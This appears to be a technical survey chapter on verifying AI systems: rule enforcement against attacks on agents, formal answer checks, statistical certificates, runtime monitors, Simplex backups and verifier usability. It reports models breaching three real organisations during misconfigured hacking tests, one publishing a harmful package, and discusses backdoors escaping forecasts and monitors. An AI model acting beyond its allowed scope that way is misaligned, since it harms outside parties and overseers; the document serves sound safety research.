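The response to a violation matters almost as much as the rule. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) compared three responses on AgentDyn, using the same rules and the same model, Qwen3 235B. Ending the run at the first violation lowered task success by 36.2 points. Telling the agent that it had broken a security policy and letting it continue lowered success by 10.5 points. When the message also named the failed condition and suggested where to find acceptable values, success rose by 6.5 points to 61 percent, and no attack succeeded. Other designs still lose tasks when an attack interrupts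 them. *Kairos* (2026) reports that its monitor hardly affected the completion rate on open-ended tasks when there was no attack (51.7 percent, against 53.3 percent without the monitor), but lowered it from 55.5 to 37.1 percent under attack.

Rules can also make an agent more successful when the task includes obeying them. On τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, an airline agent fails if it cancels a ticket that the airline's policy does not allow it to cancel. FORGE raised average success on the airline tasks from 74.7 to 81.5 percent across three recent models. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports a larger gain from four short checks, which raised a cheap model's success from 29.6 to 42.0 percent. In 78 percent of the failures examined from runs without the checks, the booking database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an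 error.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote their policy in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs. Unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden calls, while guarded agents made none. Task success did not change significantly when the agent received the violated rule and a hint.

### Mistakes in the rules

A program that enforces a rule perfectly will also enforce a mistaken one. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that a deterministic policy is not necessarily correct or complete. One of the four checks by Reddy and colleagues was right all 161 times it blocked a call, but another was right only 5 percent of the times it blocked one. Their software also lets a call through if a check crashes, which avoids blocking legitimate bookings but would be a poor choice for payments.

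Companies already have policies in ordinary language, so many researchers ask a language model to translate them into rules. Wang and colleagues found that such rules for household robots caught only 70.96 percent of hazards, though 95.56 percent of the cases they flagged were real hazards. Palumbo and colleagues say the translation has no formal guarantee. They check that at least one rule covers each requirement and that each rule has a basis in the original text. The manufacturer can also test the rules as it would test an ordinary specification, for example by running them on a recorded fraud to see whether they block it.

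### Checking answers against a written policy

Some written answers are also precise enough to check. Amazon Web Services sells a feature called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a language model's answers with a customer's policy. Suppose the manufacturer accepts returns within 30 days if the box is unopened:

1. A language model translates the policy into a formula, such as returnable ⇔ (days ≤ 30 and unopened), and a person reviews it.
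2. A customer asks about a sealed box that he bought 40 days ago, and the manufacturer's chatbot says he may return it.
3. A language model translates the conversation into days = 40, unopened = true and returnable = true.
4. A logical solver finds that these values contradict the formula, and the program reports the answer as invalid.

The solver's step is a proof, but the translations in steps 1 and 3 are not. If the customer writes that he bought the box "last month", the translator may translate this as 30 days, and the solver will correctly prove a conclusion about the wrong number. The checks also don't cover matters outside the policy, such as whether the answer is polite or the bolts are safe.

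Amazon advertised "up to 99%" verification accuracy when it released the feature in August 2025. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by Amazon researchers (Bayless et al., 2025), reports that their method exceeded 99 percent soundness, meaning it almost never approved an invalid statement. The method translates each statement several times and compares the results, which reduces translation errors but does not rule out a mistake that every translation shares.

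Both figures come from the company, and neither shows how many correct answers the program refuses to approve. A checker could approve none of 100 wrong answers but only 100 of 900 correct ones, which would leave the manufacturer's staff to handle the other 800 correct answers. An independent test should use policies and questions that the developers have not seen, and count both the wrong answers approved and the correct answers refused.

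### Certificates for a distribution of prompts

Most questions about a language model can't be written as a formula, so the evidence is statistical. The tester first defines a distribution of prompts, which takes the place of the perturbation set. For example, *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2024) puts random prefixes in front of questions that differ only in a person's demographic group, such as gender. Some prefixes consist of random tokens, and others mix parts of known jailbreaks. The paper samples prefixes, uses a program to judge whether the answers are biased, and computes a Clopper–Pearson bound on the rate of biased answers.

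If 50 sampled prompts produce no bad answers, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5.8 percent of prompts from this distribution do. However, this bound covers only answers that the checking program flags as bad. If the program misses one bad answer in ten, the limit on the true rate rises to 5.8 / 0.9, or 6.4 percent. The bound also does not apply to an attacker who writes a prompt that the distribution would hardly ever produce.

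A model that answers millions of questions may still produce rare outputs that a test of a few thousand is likely to miss. Jones and co-authors (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict these. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability p that the model produces the unwanted output, which can be tiny. For a specific text, they can calculate it from the probabilities that the model gives to each token, without waiting for the text to appear. They then convert p into the score

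−ln(−ln p)

and find that the highest scores grow predictably with the number of prompts.

Suppose the most dangerous of 10 prompts has a probability of 3 in 10 billion, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in a million. The quantity −ln p falls from about 21.9 to 13.8, so each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −ln p by about 0.79. At that rate, a further thousandfold increase would halve it to 6.9. The forecast probability for the most dangerous of a million prompts is therefore about 1 in 1,000, although the tester has tried only 1,000.

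Jones and co-authors report that such forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they tested, for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemicals. A forecast is weaker than a confidence bound because it assumes that the trend continues. If the model has a backdoor that only a certain phrase triggers, and no test prompt is close to that phrase, the forecast will not account for the backdoor.

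Benchmarks for language models often contain groups of related questions, such as ten about the same passage of text. A model that misreads the passage will probably get several of them wrong. If groups contain m questions each and r is the correlation between results in the same group, the usual standard error must be multiplied by

√(1 + (m − 1)r).

If a model gets 80 percent of 1,000 questions right, the usual formula gives a standard error of 1.3 points. If the questions come in groups of ten and results within each group have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error rises to 3.0 points, so a 3-point lead over another model could easily be luck. Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that correcting for groups can more than triple the standard error on popular benchmarks. He also recommends comparing two models question by question, which removes the variation they share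 because they tend to get the same questions wrong.

### Proofs from a model's internals

A proof about the language model itself would not depend on sampled prompts, but researchers can write useful proofs only for tiny models. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and co-authors (2024) used knowledge of a network's internal workings to shorten the proof. They trained single-layer transformers to read a few numbers and output the largest. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 16.8 million possible inputs. A computer can check them all, but they aimed to prove a good lower bound on accuracy with much less work.

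The networks solve the task by giving more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever gets the most attention. A proof can follow the same two steps:

1. For each possible largest number, use the weights to calculate how much attention the smaller numbers could take away from it in the worst case.
2. Check whether the copied signal is still strong enough to make the right answer win.

Many inputs share the same worst case, so the computer checks far fewer cases than there are inputs. Gross and co-authors tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks and found that a more accurate understanding of the network led to tighter bounds.

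The obstacle to a short proof is the part of the weights that nobody can explain. This part looks like noise, and a short proof has to assume that all of it works against the right answer at once. These worst-case errors add up, even though the actual errors mostly cancel when the network runs. More layers would give the errors more chances to accumulate. In later work on small networks that learn abstract algebra, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 percent of their networks, in about 30 percent of the time that checking every input would take. Both studies used networks far smaller than a commercial language model, on tasks where a formula defines the right answer.

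### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

Dalrymple and co-authors (2024), who include Seshia, proposed a way to get strong guarantees without explaining the network. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a system with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to checking, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

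For an electricity grid, the world model would describe power lines, generators and possible demand. The specification might require that no line ever overheats. An untrusted AI system could propose control plans, and the verifier would have to prove that each plan met this requirement before it took effect. Where certainty is impossible, the proof might establish only an upper limit on the probability of harm.

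Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof is about symbols, so its value in the physical world depends entirely on the world model. He thinks engineers cannot build good enough models for the threats that worry people most. For instance, to prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, they would need an extremely detailed model of the human body. Even with a perfect model, they would have to measure the starting conditions precisely and keep inspecting the machines to check that they still match the model. He also doubts that AI systems will become able to build such models before the dangers arrive.

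Dalrymple and co-authors accept that every guarantee is relative to a world model. They argue that the model need not be exact if it represents its own uncertainty, so that the proof covers every possibility the evidence leaves open. But covering more possibilities may leave the verifier unable to prove anything useful, and loose bounds cause the same problem for neural networks. A more practical approach is to choose a property that can be verified without the hard prediction. For example, proving that a DNA synthesiser makes only sequences from an approved list requires no model of the human body, although such a synthesiser will also refuse harmless new sequences.

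The evidence on agents fits this division. FORGE is a small version of the proposal, with its record of events as the world model, the Datalog rules as the specification and the Datalog engine as the verifier. It works because its world model covers only messages and tool calls. That is enough to express a rule against sending secrets to outsiders, but not a rule against helping someone make a poison.

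ARIA, a British research funding agency, has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple set up. It aims to build a "gatekeeper" that checks an AI system's actions in areas such as energy networks. By the start of 2026, its published results were mostly mathematical theory and early tools for writing world models and proofs. This work is necessary for the proposal, but answering Dickson's objection about complex surroundings would take a demonstration on a system that engineers cannot already model well.

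### Two specifications that failed

Dickson concentrates on world models, but a specification can also fail when a task takes place entirely inside a computer. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real programming problems. A program counts as solving a problem if it passes a set of tests, so the tests are the specification. Professional developers screened all the problems before OpenAI released the set in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, which found that at least 59.4 percent had tests that rejected correct solutions.

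That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. If their tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84 percent. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores. The auditors chose problems that models often failed, so the 59.4 percent does not apply to the rest of the benchmark.

The second failure concerned the operational domain. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the evaluations were misconfigured and the incidents dated back to April. One model had published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems.

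A test of hacking skill rewards an agent for breaking into targets and assumes that all of them belong to the test. Here the assumption was false, and an agent could reach a real organisation while carrying out its assigned task. Developers can turn such an assumption into a property that a program enforces, such as "no connection goes to an address outside this list". The program must run outside the agent's control and cover every route to the internet. It would also help to test the program by attempting a harmless connection to a forbidden address before the evaluation starts, because the list alone doesn't show whether it is enforced.

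Both errors matter for the safety cases that developers now publish. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy around regular risk reports, in which it argues from evidence about what its models can do and how it controls them. Much of that evidence comes from tests like those above, and some of the claims depend on wording that no tool can check. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic stated that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. An outside assessor can repeat the tests and recalculate the error bars. To dispute the judgement, the assessor also needs to know which result would have crossed the threshold, and the developer should write that down before running the tests.

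## Keeping the evidence valid after deployment

An acceptance test covers one network, one source of inputs and one set of attackers, all of which can change after deployment. Regulators increasingly expect companies to monitor for such changes but mostly don't specify how, so the bolt manufacturer should decide in advance what to check and how to respond.

| Assumption | Check | Trigger | Response |
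|---|---|---|---|
| Same network | Compare file hashes at every start | Any difference | Stop the system and verify the new version |
| Same kinds of input | Have inspectors examine a random sample of bolts | An alarm from a statistical monitor, or a new camera or supplier | Send bolts to inspectors, find the cause, test on new samples |
| Same attackers | Review fraud cases and newly published attacks | A stronger attack, leaked weights, or the expiry date of the last attack test | Repeat the attacks, and redo the proofs if attackers can make larger changes |

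### When the network changes

Developers often fine-tune a network on new examples, prune it by removing unimportant weights, or quantise it. A proof for the old weights does not cover the new ones, but it can reduce the work of verifying them. Much of the work in branch and bound is finding which neurons to split on, and a slightly changed network usually needs similar splits. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that reuses the splits from the old proof.

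For the small network with y = h₁ + h₂, the proof that y is at most 2.5 took five calculations. Two of them gave bounds that were too weak and only led to further splits. Suppose fine-tuning changes the output to y = 1.05h₁ + h₂. The verifier can now start with the three cases that completed the old proof:

- If z₁ ≤ 0, then y ≤ z₂/2 + 1 ≤ 2.
- If z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0, then y = 2.05x₁ + 0.05x₂ ≤ 2.1.
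- If z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0, then y = 1.05x₁ + 1.05x₂ ≤ 2.1.

The property therefore still holds, and the new proof took three calculations instead of five. Reusing the old splits is sound because the three cases cover every input whatever the weights are, and the verifier recalculates each bound. Unsuitable splits can slow the verifier down but cannot produce a false proof. IVAN also drops splits that barely improved the old bounds. It works only when both networks have the same structure, so it can't help if the developer adds a layer.

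The table shows how many times as fast IVAN was as verification from scratch. A value below 1 means that it was slower.

| Network | 16-bit quantisation | 8-bit quantisation | Weights changed randomly by 5% | Weights changed randomly by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 512 neurons | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, 9,508 neurons | 3.09 | 1.71 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,852 neurons | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
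| CIFAR-10, 6,244 neurons | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, 6,756 neurons | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

IVAN helped most with difficult properties, in one case cutting verification time from 76 seconds to under 2. It was slightly slower on easy properties, where storing the splits takes more time than it saves. When Ugare and colleagues changed the weights by 10 percent, four of the five networks took longer to verify with IVAN than from scratch, because the old splits were no longer a good fit for the changed networks.

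In *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the old proof to search first where a counterexample seems most likely. On 1,445 problems from 15 pruned or quantised networks, their tool Olive had a higher average speed-up than IVAN for 14 of the networks. Nearly all of the gain came from properties that the new network violated. Where the property held, Olive was about as fast as IVAN, because both had to check every case. Both were also faster than α,β-CROWN, which started from scratch, but α,β-CROWN can run much faster with a graphics processor, and the test computer apparently had none.

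*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reuses facts about failed branches, like those that NeuralSAT records, to answer narrower questions about the same network, such as those with a smaller perturbation budget. This made verification up to 1.9 times as fast. The facts don't carry over to a retrained network, because new weights could create a counterexample in a case that the old proof had ruled out.

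A template is a set of intermediate values for which the verifier has already proved the property. If a new query's values after layer k fit inside the template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. From the cost model that Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) give in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, it follows that

time with templates / time without = 1 + overhead − ρ × (L − k) / L,

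where L is the number of layers and ρ the share of queries that fit. Suppose a network has seven layers, the template comes after the second, and the overhead is 10 percent. If 60 percent of queries fit, the time falls by a third. If only 10 percent fit, it rises by 3 percent. The tool that Das and colleagues built estimates ρ from a few queries and doesn't use templates where they are unlikely to help. It was 1.13 times as fast on average as an earlier template method.

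Certificates from randomized smoothing are easier to transfer. If the old network gives the same answer on at least a share p_A of noisy copies, and the new network disagrees with it on at most a share ζ, the new one gives that answer on at least p_A − ζ. Estimating a very small disagreement rate takes few samples, typically 10,000 copies instead of 100,000 according to *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023). In the earlier example, p_A was at least 0.989 and the radius was 1.15. If the two networks disagree on 20 of 10,000 copies, ζ is at most 0.0038 with 99.9 percent confidence, and the radius shrinks to about 1.09. The risk of a false certificate rises from 0.1 percent to at most 0.2 percent. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports speed-ups of up to 4.1 times.

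### An alarm that seldom fires falsely

A worn lamp or a new supplier can raise the classifier's error rate without any attack. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a monitor should warn when harm increases significantly, not whenever the inputs change. To measure harm, the manufacturer needs correct labels for some recent bolts, though the labels may arrive late.

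In the acceptance test, the deep network got 5 percent of unedited cracked bolts wrong. Suppose the manufacturer tolerates up to 10 percent in use. Inspectors examine a random sample of each delivery, whatever the classifier answered, and update a score each time they find a cracked bolt. The score starts at 1. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, multiply it after each result by

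1 + λ(z − ε),

where z is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, ε is the tolerated error rate, and λ is the size of a bet that the true rate is higher. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 1, a wrong answer multiplies the score by 1.9 and a right answer by 0.9. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 100. If eight of the first ten answers are wrong, the score is 1.9⁸ × 0.9² = 138, so the alarm has gone off. If seven are wrong, the score is 65 and monitoring continues.

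This alarm has at most a 1 percent chance of ever firing falsely, however long the monitor runs. If the error rate is exactly 10 percent, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, and at lower rates it is below 1. The expected score therefore never exceeds its starting value of 1, even if the manufacturer freezes the score once it reaches 100. If more than 1 percent of such monitors reached 100, the average score across all of them would be above 0.01 × 100 = 1, which is impossible. This bound, called Ville's inequality, still holds if λ changes over time, as long as each bet depends only on past results and cannot make the score negative.

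The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed ones. If the error rate is 30 percent from the start, the alarm takes about 40 cracked bolts on average, and at 20 percent it takes about 110. A long period with few errors can delay it further. After 200 cracked bolts with ten errors, the score has fallen to about one in a million, and an error rate of 20 percent would then take over 400 more cracked bolts to trigger the alarm. To limit this delay, the manufacturer could restart the score every month. Raising the threshold to 1,200 would then keep the total chance of a false alarm over a year at or below 1 percent.

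Some monitors need no labels. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (2024) describes one that bets on changes in a classifier's uncertainty, and also gives 100 as an alarm threshold. The monitor's score reached 10²⁰⁰ on corrupted ImageNet photographs. But a classifier's uncertainty can change without its answers getting worse.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines two monitors to find the cause of an alarm. One tracks inputs alone, and the other tracks inputs and outcomes. In the paper's example, a model predicts sepsis from a patient's age. If the hospital starts to see slightly younger patients, whom the model handles well, *WATCH* adapts and raises no alarm. If much older patients arrive, both monitors react. If a new microbe makes children sicker, only the monitor that includes outcomes reacts, because the patients' ages have not changed.

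*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) applies the same betting method to controllers. A certificate for a system with random disturbances assigns each state a number that should not rise on average. The monitor bets that the number does rise, so an alarm suggests that the proof's model no longer fits the system.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector estimates how much each individual input differs from the training data, without needing a label. The manufacturer could use one to send unfamiliar photographs to an inspector. Testers often set a detector to classify 95 percent of either the familiar or the unfamiliar images correctly, then report its error rate on the other group.

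Recent results on this measure vary widely. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tested 21 detectors on unfamiliar images taken from ImageNet's own validation set, and the lowest error rate for any combination of detector and network was 64.4 percent. One network had an error rate of 65.0 percent on this test but averaged 21.2 percent on other datasets. Some of the error in older tests came from unsuitable test images, and removing them from 11 datasets lowered the average error rate from 22.6 to 12.2 percent.

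A buyer can't choose a detector by its ranking alone. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that the best detector changed from one type of image to another. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated moon lander. Corrupted sensor readings were easy to detect, but the detector that best identified changes in how the craft moved took time to detect them. A craft may crash during such a delay, so the developer of its controller should measure the delay as well as the error rate.

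Detectors provide even less protection against an attacker, who can look for an input that fools both the classifier and the detector. Suppose the manufacturer flags any photograph whose average brightness is unusual. The supplier's edit to fool the linear bolt classifier darkens 50 pixels by 0.03 and brightens the other 50 by the same amount, so the average doesn't change. A learned detector is harder to analyse, but an attacker who can query it can use its score to guide the search. The betting monitor reacts only after many errors, and a supplier who gets one cracked bolt passed would multiply its score by at most 1.9.

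If the unfamiliar inputs are legitimate, the manufacturer can widen the operational domain and try to extend the proof. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, first check whether the enlarged set of inputs still produces intermediate values that the old proof covers. In one example, two inputs originally range from −1 to 1, and the old proof covers values up to 12 for a neuron in the second layer. When the upper limit of both inputs rises to 1.1, interval arithmetic gives a bound of 12.4, which is too high. An exact calculation for the first two layers gives 6.2, so the rest of the old proof still applies. In tests on a model car, the quickest of these checks took 0.16 percent of the time needed for the original verification.

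### When attackers change

Results from attack tests should expire after a set period, perhaps six months, because a better attack can overturn them. They should expire sooner if someone publishes a stronger attack or the weights leak. Proofs need no fixed expiry date, but they expire when the weights, the software or the perturbation set changes.

In the worked acceptance test, 800 of 1,000 photographs had a proof, 120 had failed and 80 were undecided. When a new attack appears, the manufacturer only has to try it on those 80. If it succeeds on 60 of them, the upper limit on the share of safe bolts falls from 0.90 to about 0.84. The lower limit stays at 0.774, so the network still meets the 75 percent requirement. But if suppliers become able to change each pixel by 0.04 instead of 0.03, only the 120 failures carry over, and all 800 proofs have to be redone.

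A changed network needs a new acceptance test. The manufacturer can use the same photographs again if nobody used them to develop the new version. If the developer fine-tuned the network on the photographs it got wrong, the manufacturer needs a new random sample.

Retests, like repeated checks in a sequential test, have to share the permitted 5 percent error. The manufacturer can allow 2.5 percent for the first test, 1.25 percent for the second, and half the previous allowance for each later one. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the first test needs 3,688 trials without a failure. A supplier can resubmit a rejected network as often as it likes, but each retest needs about 693 more failure-free trials than the one before.

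### Handing control to a simple backup

The Simplex architecture lets a learned controller operate a machine while a separate program, the decision module, monitors it. If the learned controller is about to cause danger, the decision module hands control to a simpler backup controller. The safety proof covers only the backup and the switch to it, so developers can retrain the learned controller without redoing the proof.

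Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second, and its backup controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. But the decision module acts only every 0.1 seconds, and the learned controller could accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared between decisions. The car could travel 2.0 metres in that time and then need another 40.8 to stop. The backup must therefore take over if the gap is less than about 42.8 metres.

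*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup can keep the system safe from there. The developer has to prove that

1. every recoverable state meets the safety requirements
2. the backup, starting from any recoverable state, reaches only recoverable states
3. whenever the decision module leaves the learned controller in charge, nothing that controller can do before the next check leads out of the recoverable states.

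If the system starts in a recoverable state, it stays safe indefinitely. The proof assumes an accurate model of the car and correct measurements. On a wet road, where the brakes achieve a deceleration of only 3 metres per second squared, the car needs about 67 metres to stop, so a switch at 42.8 metres comes too late. The switch also fails if a camera network overestimates the gap, unless the margin allows for that error.

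*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching logic the key challenge. Its program calculates where the vehicle could go next and switches to the backup if this region touches an obstacle or another vehicle's region. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) uses a certificate to derive checks that need less computation. In experiments on a small electricity grid, the system switched to the backup only shortly before a violation became unavoidable, and the grid stayed safe when an attacker altered the learned controller's inputs. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses checks during operation when the backup is too complex to verify in advance. This method prevented collisions between simulated F-16 aircraft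 whose neural controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands.

Shielding applies the same idea to single actions. A shield checks each action the learned controller proposes and replaces it only if the action could lead out of the recoverable states, much as action rules block an agent's tool calls. The developer must prove that every recoverable state has at least one permitted action that leads to another recoverable state. Otherwise the system could reach a state where the shield has to block every action.

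Switching to the backup too readily wastes the learned controller's better performance. If the developer assumes wet-road braking at all times, the backup takes over at 70 metres, even on a dry road, where 43 metres would be enough. If the learned controller averages 20 metres per second and the backup averages 12, a car that spends a quarter of its time under the backup averages 18.

The two controllers can also alternate rapidly, which engineers call chattering. When the car is following another, for example, the backup can brake until the gap is just wide enough, then the learned controller takes over and closes it, and the backup brakes again. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chattering among the drawbacks of safety filters, which correct a controller's actions. The developer can reduce chattering by making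 the backup return control only when the gap is much wider than the limit for taking over, for instance at 60 metres instead of 43.

The traditional Simplex design never returns control from the backup to the main controller. This prevents rapid switching between the two, known as chattering, but it means one brief problem can leave the backup in charge permanently. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) added a rule for returning control in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, and retrained the learned controller after it had proposed an unsafe action. They tried this on a ground robot and an artificial pancreas.

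The bolt classifier's backup is a human inspector. Switching to the backup is simpler here because a bolt can wait safely in a box, but false alarms still cost money. If a detector flags 5 percent of 10,000 ordinary photographs a day, inspectors must examine 500 bolts a day. A dishonest supplier could also submit hundreds of strange photographs to overload the inspectors. The manufacturer should hold any deliveries the inspectors cannot get to rather than let the classifier accept them unchecked.

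## Verification tools for people who are not specialists

The bolt manufacturer may employ nobody who has run a verifier. Suppose a supplier delivers a deep network that labels photographs of bolts "cracked" or "intact", and one of the manufacturer's engineers has a day to find out how well it withstands edited image files. She can get a useful first result in that time if she has the network's file and photographs of 100 randomly chosen cracked bolts.

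### A first session

1. Get the network into a standard format. The tools in the 2025 competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe all read ONNX files. If the supplier uses another format, she converts the network after switching it to evaluation mode, which turns off random steps meant only for training. She then runs both versions on the 100 photographs and compares the scores. The verifier may still reject the file, because tools differ in the types of layer they support, as *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* documents.
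2. Choose a property template. Local robustness suits edited files. The query gives each pixel a lowest and a highest brightness, then describes the violation, which is that "intact" scores at least as high as "cracked". A photograph with 100 pixels needs 200 limits, so she writes them with a script.
3. Set the perturbation size. The threat model allows a change of 0.03 per pixel in the uploaded file. If the supplier's program subtracts 0.5 from each brightness and divides the result by 0.25, the same edit reaches the network as a change of 0.12, and the query must use 0.12.
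4. Try a perturbation size of zero. The verifier should prove the property for every photograph that the network labels correctly and refute it for the others. Any other result suggests that the script converts the photographs wrongly or mixes up the classes.
5. Run an attack at the full size. This usually takes minutes, and every success is a counterexample.
6. Run the verifier on the remaining photographs, with a time limit for each. At two minutes each, 85 photographs take less than three hours.

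Suppose the network gets 5 of the 100 photographs wrong before any edit, and the attack succeeds on 10 more. For the other 85, the verifier returns 70 proofs, 3 counterexamples, 4 answers of "unknown" and 8 timeouts.

| Outcome | What the engineer may claim | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | No allowed edit to this photograph gets the bolt passed, if the verifier is sound and the delivered program matches the file | Keep the query, the file's hash and the tool's version |
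| Violated | At least one allowed edit gets this bolt passed | Run the counterexample through the delivered program |
| Unknown | Nothing about edits to this photograph | Try other settings or another tool, since more time may not help |
| Timeout | Nothing about edits to this photograph | Allow more time or try another tool |

Many tools print "unsat" for a proof and "sat" for a violation, and a newcomer can easily take "sat" for good news.

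The engineer can now state that between 70 and 82 of the 100 photographs have the property. For cracked bolts in general, the calculation from the acceptance test gives a range of 60 to 89 percent, which is wide because the sample is small. She must not drop the undecided photographs. The verifier settled 73 cases and proved 70 of them, so a careless writer could report "96 percent proved" for a network that has already failed on 18 of the 100 photographs.

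### What the tools demand

| Tool | Network and property | Computer | Licences | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | ONNX and VNN-LIB | With or without a graphics processor | Gurobi for some problems | A settings file for each type of problem |
| NeuralSAT | ONNX and VNN-LIB | Graphics processor | Gurobi | None needed, according to its developers |
| PyRAT | ONNX and VNN-LIB | With or without a graphics processor | Closed source, with a licence from CEA | Choice of methods for each problem |
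| nnenum | ONNX and VNN-LIB | Ordinary processor | None (Gurobi optional) | Choice of solver |
| NNV | ONNX and VNN-LIB | Ordinary processor for proofs | MATLAB | Developers chose a method for each benchmark |
| CAISAR | ONNX and its own specification language | Depends on the verifier it calls | Open source, but the verifiers may need licences | Choice of verifier |
| MATLAB's verification library | MATLAB networks or imported ONNX files, with properties set by function calls | Ordinary or graphics processor | MATLAB and its Deep Learning Toolbox | Few |

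Gurobi is a commercial optimiser. CEA, a French research organisation, develops both PyRAT and CAISAR. CAISAR lets an engineer write a property once and send it to several verifiers, which makes it easier to check one verifier's result against another's.

Hardware is rarely the main obstacle. In the competition, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT ran on a rented computer with one graphics processor and 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. Support is harder to buy, because university groups develop most of the tools other than MathWorks' commercially supported library. A company that has a problem with one of these tools may depend on the goodwill of a few researchers.

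The competition also helps beginners. Every team had to supply scripts that install its tool automatically, but the developers of α,β-CROWN intend their competition version only for reproducing the results and recommend the main version for everything else. The organisers also held a half-day introduction in Singapore in January 2026. The VNN-COMP website lists browser-based notebooks from that event for running verifiers and creating ONNX and VNN-LIB files.

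A company that already owns MATLAB will probably find its own library the easiest place to start. Others could begin with NeuralSAT, which ran on all the competition's main benchmarks without tuning. However, NeuralSAT gave far more faulty answers than α,β-CROWN in the 2026 competition. These two tools share code, so PyRAT is a better choice for checking either one's answers than the other.

### Where people go wrong

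There seems to be no published study of how people use neural-network verifiers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested verification tools on neural-network code, but from the perspective of an expert who already knows how to install them and analyse their results. According to *Empirical Formal Methods* (2022), the usability of many formal-methods tools has never been analysed, although over two-thirds of 130 experts in one survey called more usable tools a top priority. The closest evidence comes from studies of related tools.

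People often approve specifications that permit the harm they were meant to prevent. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people formal rules for robots playing capture the flag and asked them whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, whether some could lose, or whether no plan could obey them. Participants were right 45 percent of the time on average. They mostly recognised rules that guaranteed a win, but when the rules allowed a loss, they were wrong more often than right. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher but tended to be overconfident. Rewriting the formulas as English text or as a decision tree made no significant difference.

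The result suggests that a person's approval is weak evidence that a specification is right, although most participants had only a short introduction, and rules about behaviour over time are harder to judge than limits on pixels. The manufacturer would do better to ask its inspectors which specific edits they fear and check whether the query allows each one.

Trained engineers have similar difficulties. Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023), in *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, surveyed 41 engineers at Bosch, all with some knowledge of formal methods. Thirty of them found it at least slightly hard to spot inconsistent specifications. One said that a conflict such as x < 10 and x > 20 is obvious, but is hard to find when one condition is on y and the link between x and y appears elsewhere. Another reported that writing the model and specifications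 for a project took a couple of hours, while running the check took seconds.

Explanations seem to help engineers understand counterexamples. In a second experiment, 13 Bosch engineers first interpreted a tool's raw counterexamples, then used a version that highlighted the faulty component and the values that caused the failure. Most found the second version quicker and easier to understand. The study had no control group, and the researchers had developed the explanations themselves. For an image classifier, an engineer can get some of the same benefit by displaying the original photograph next to the altered one.

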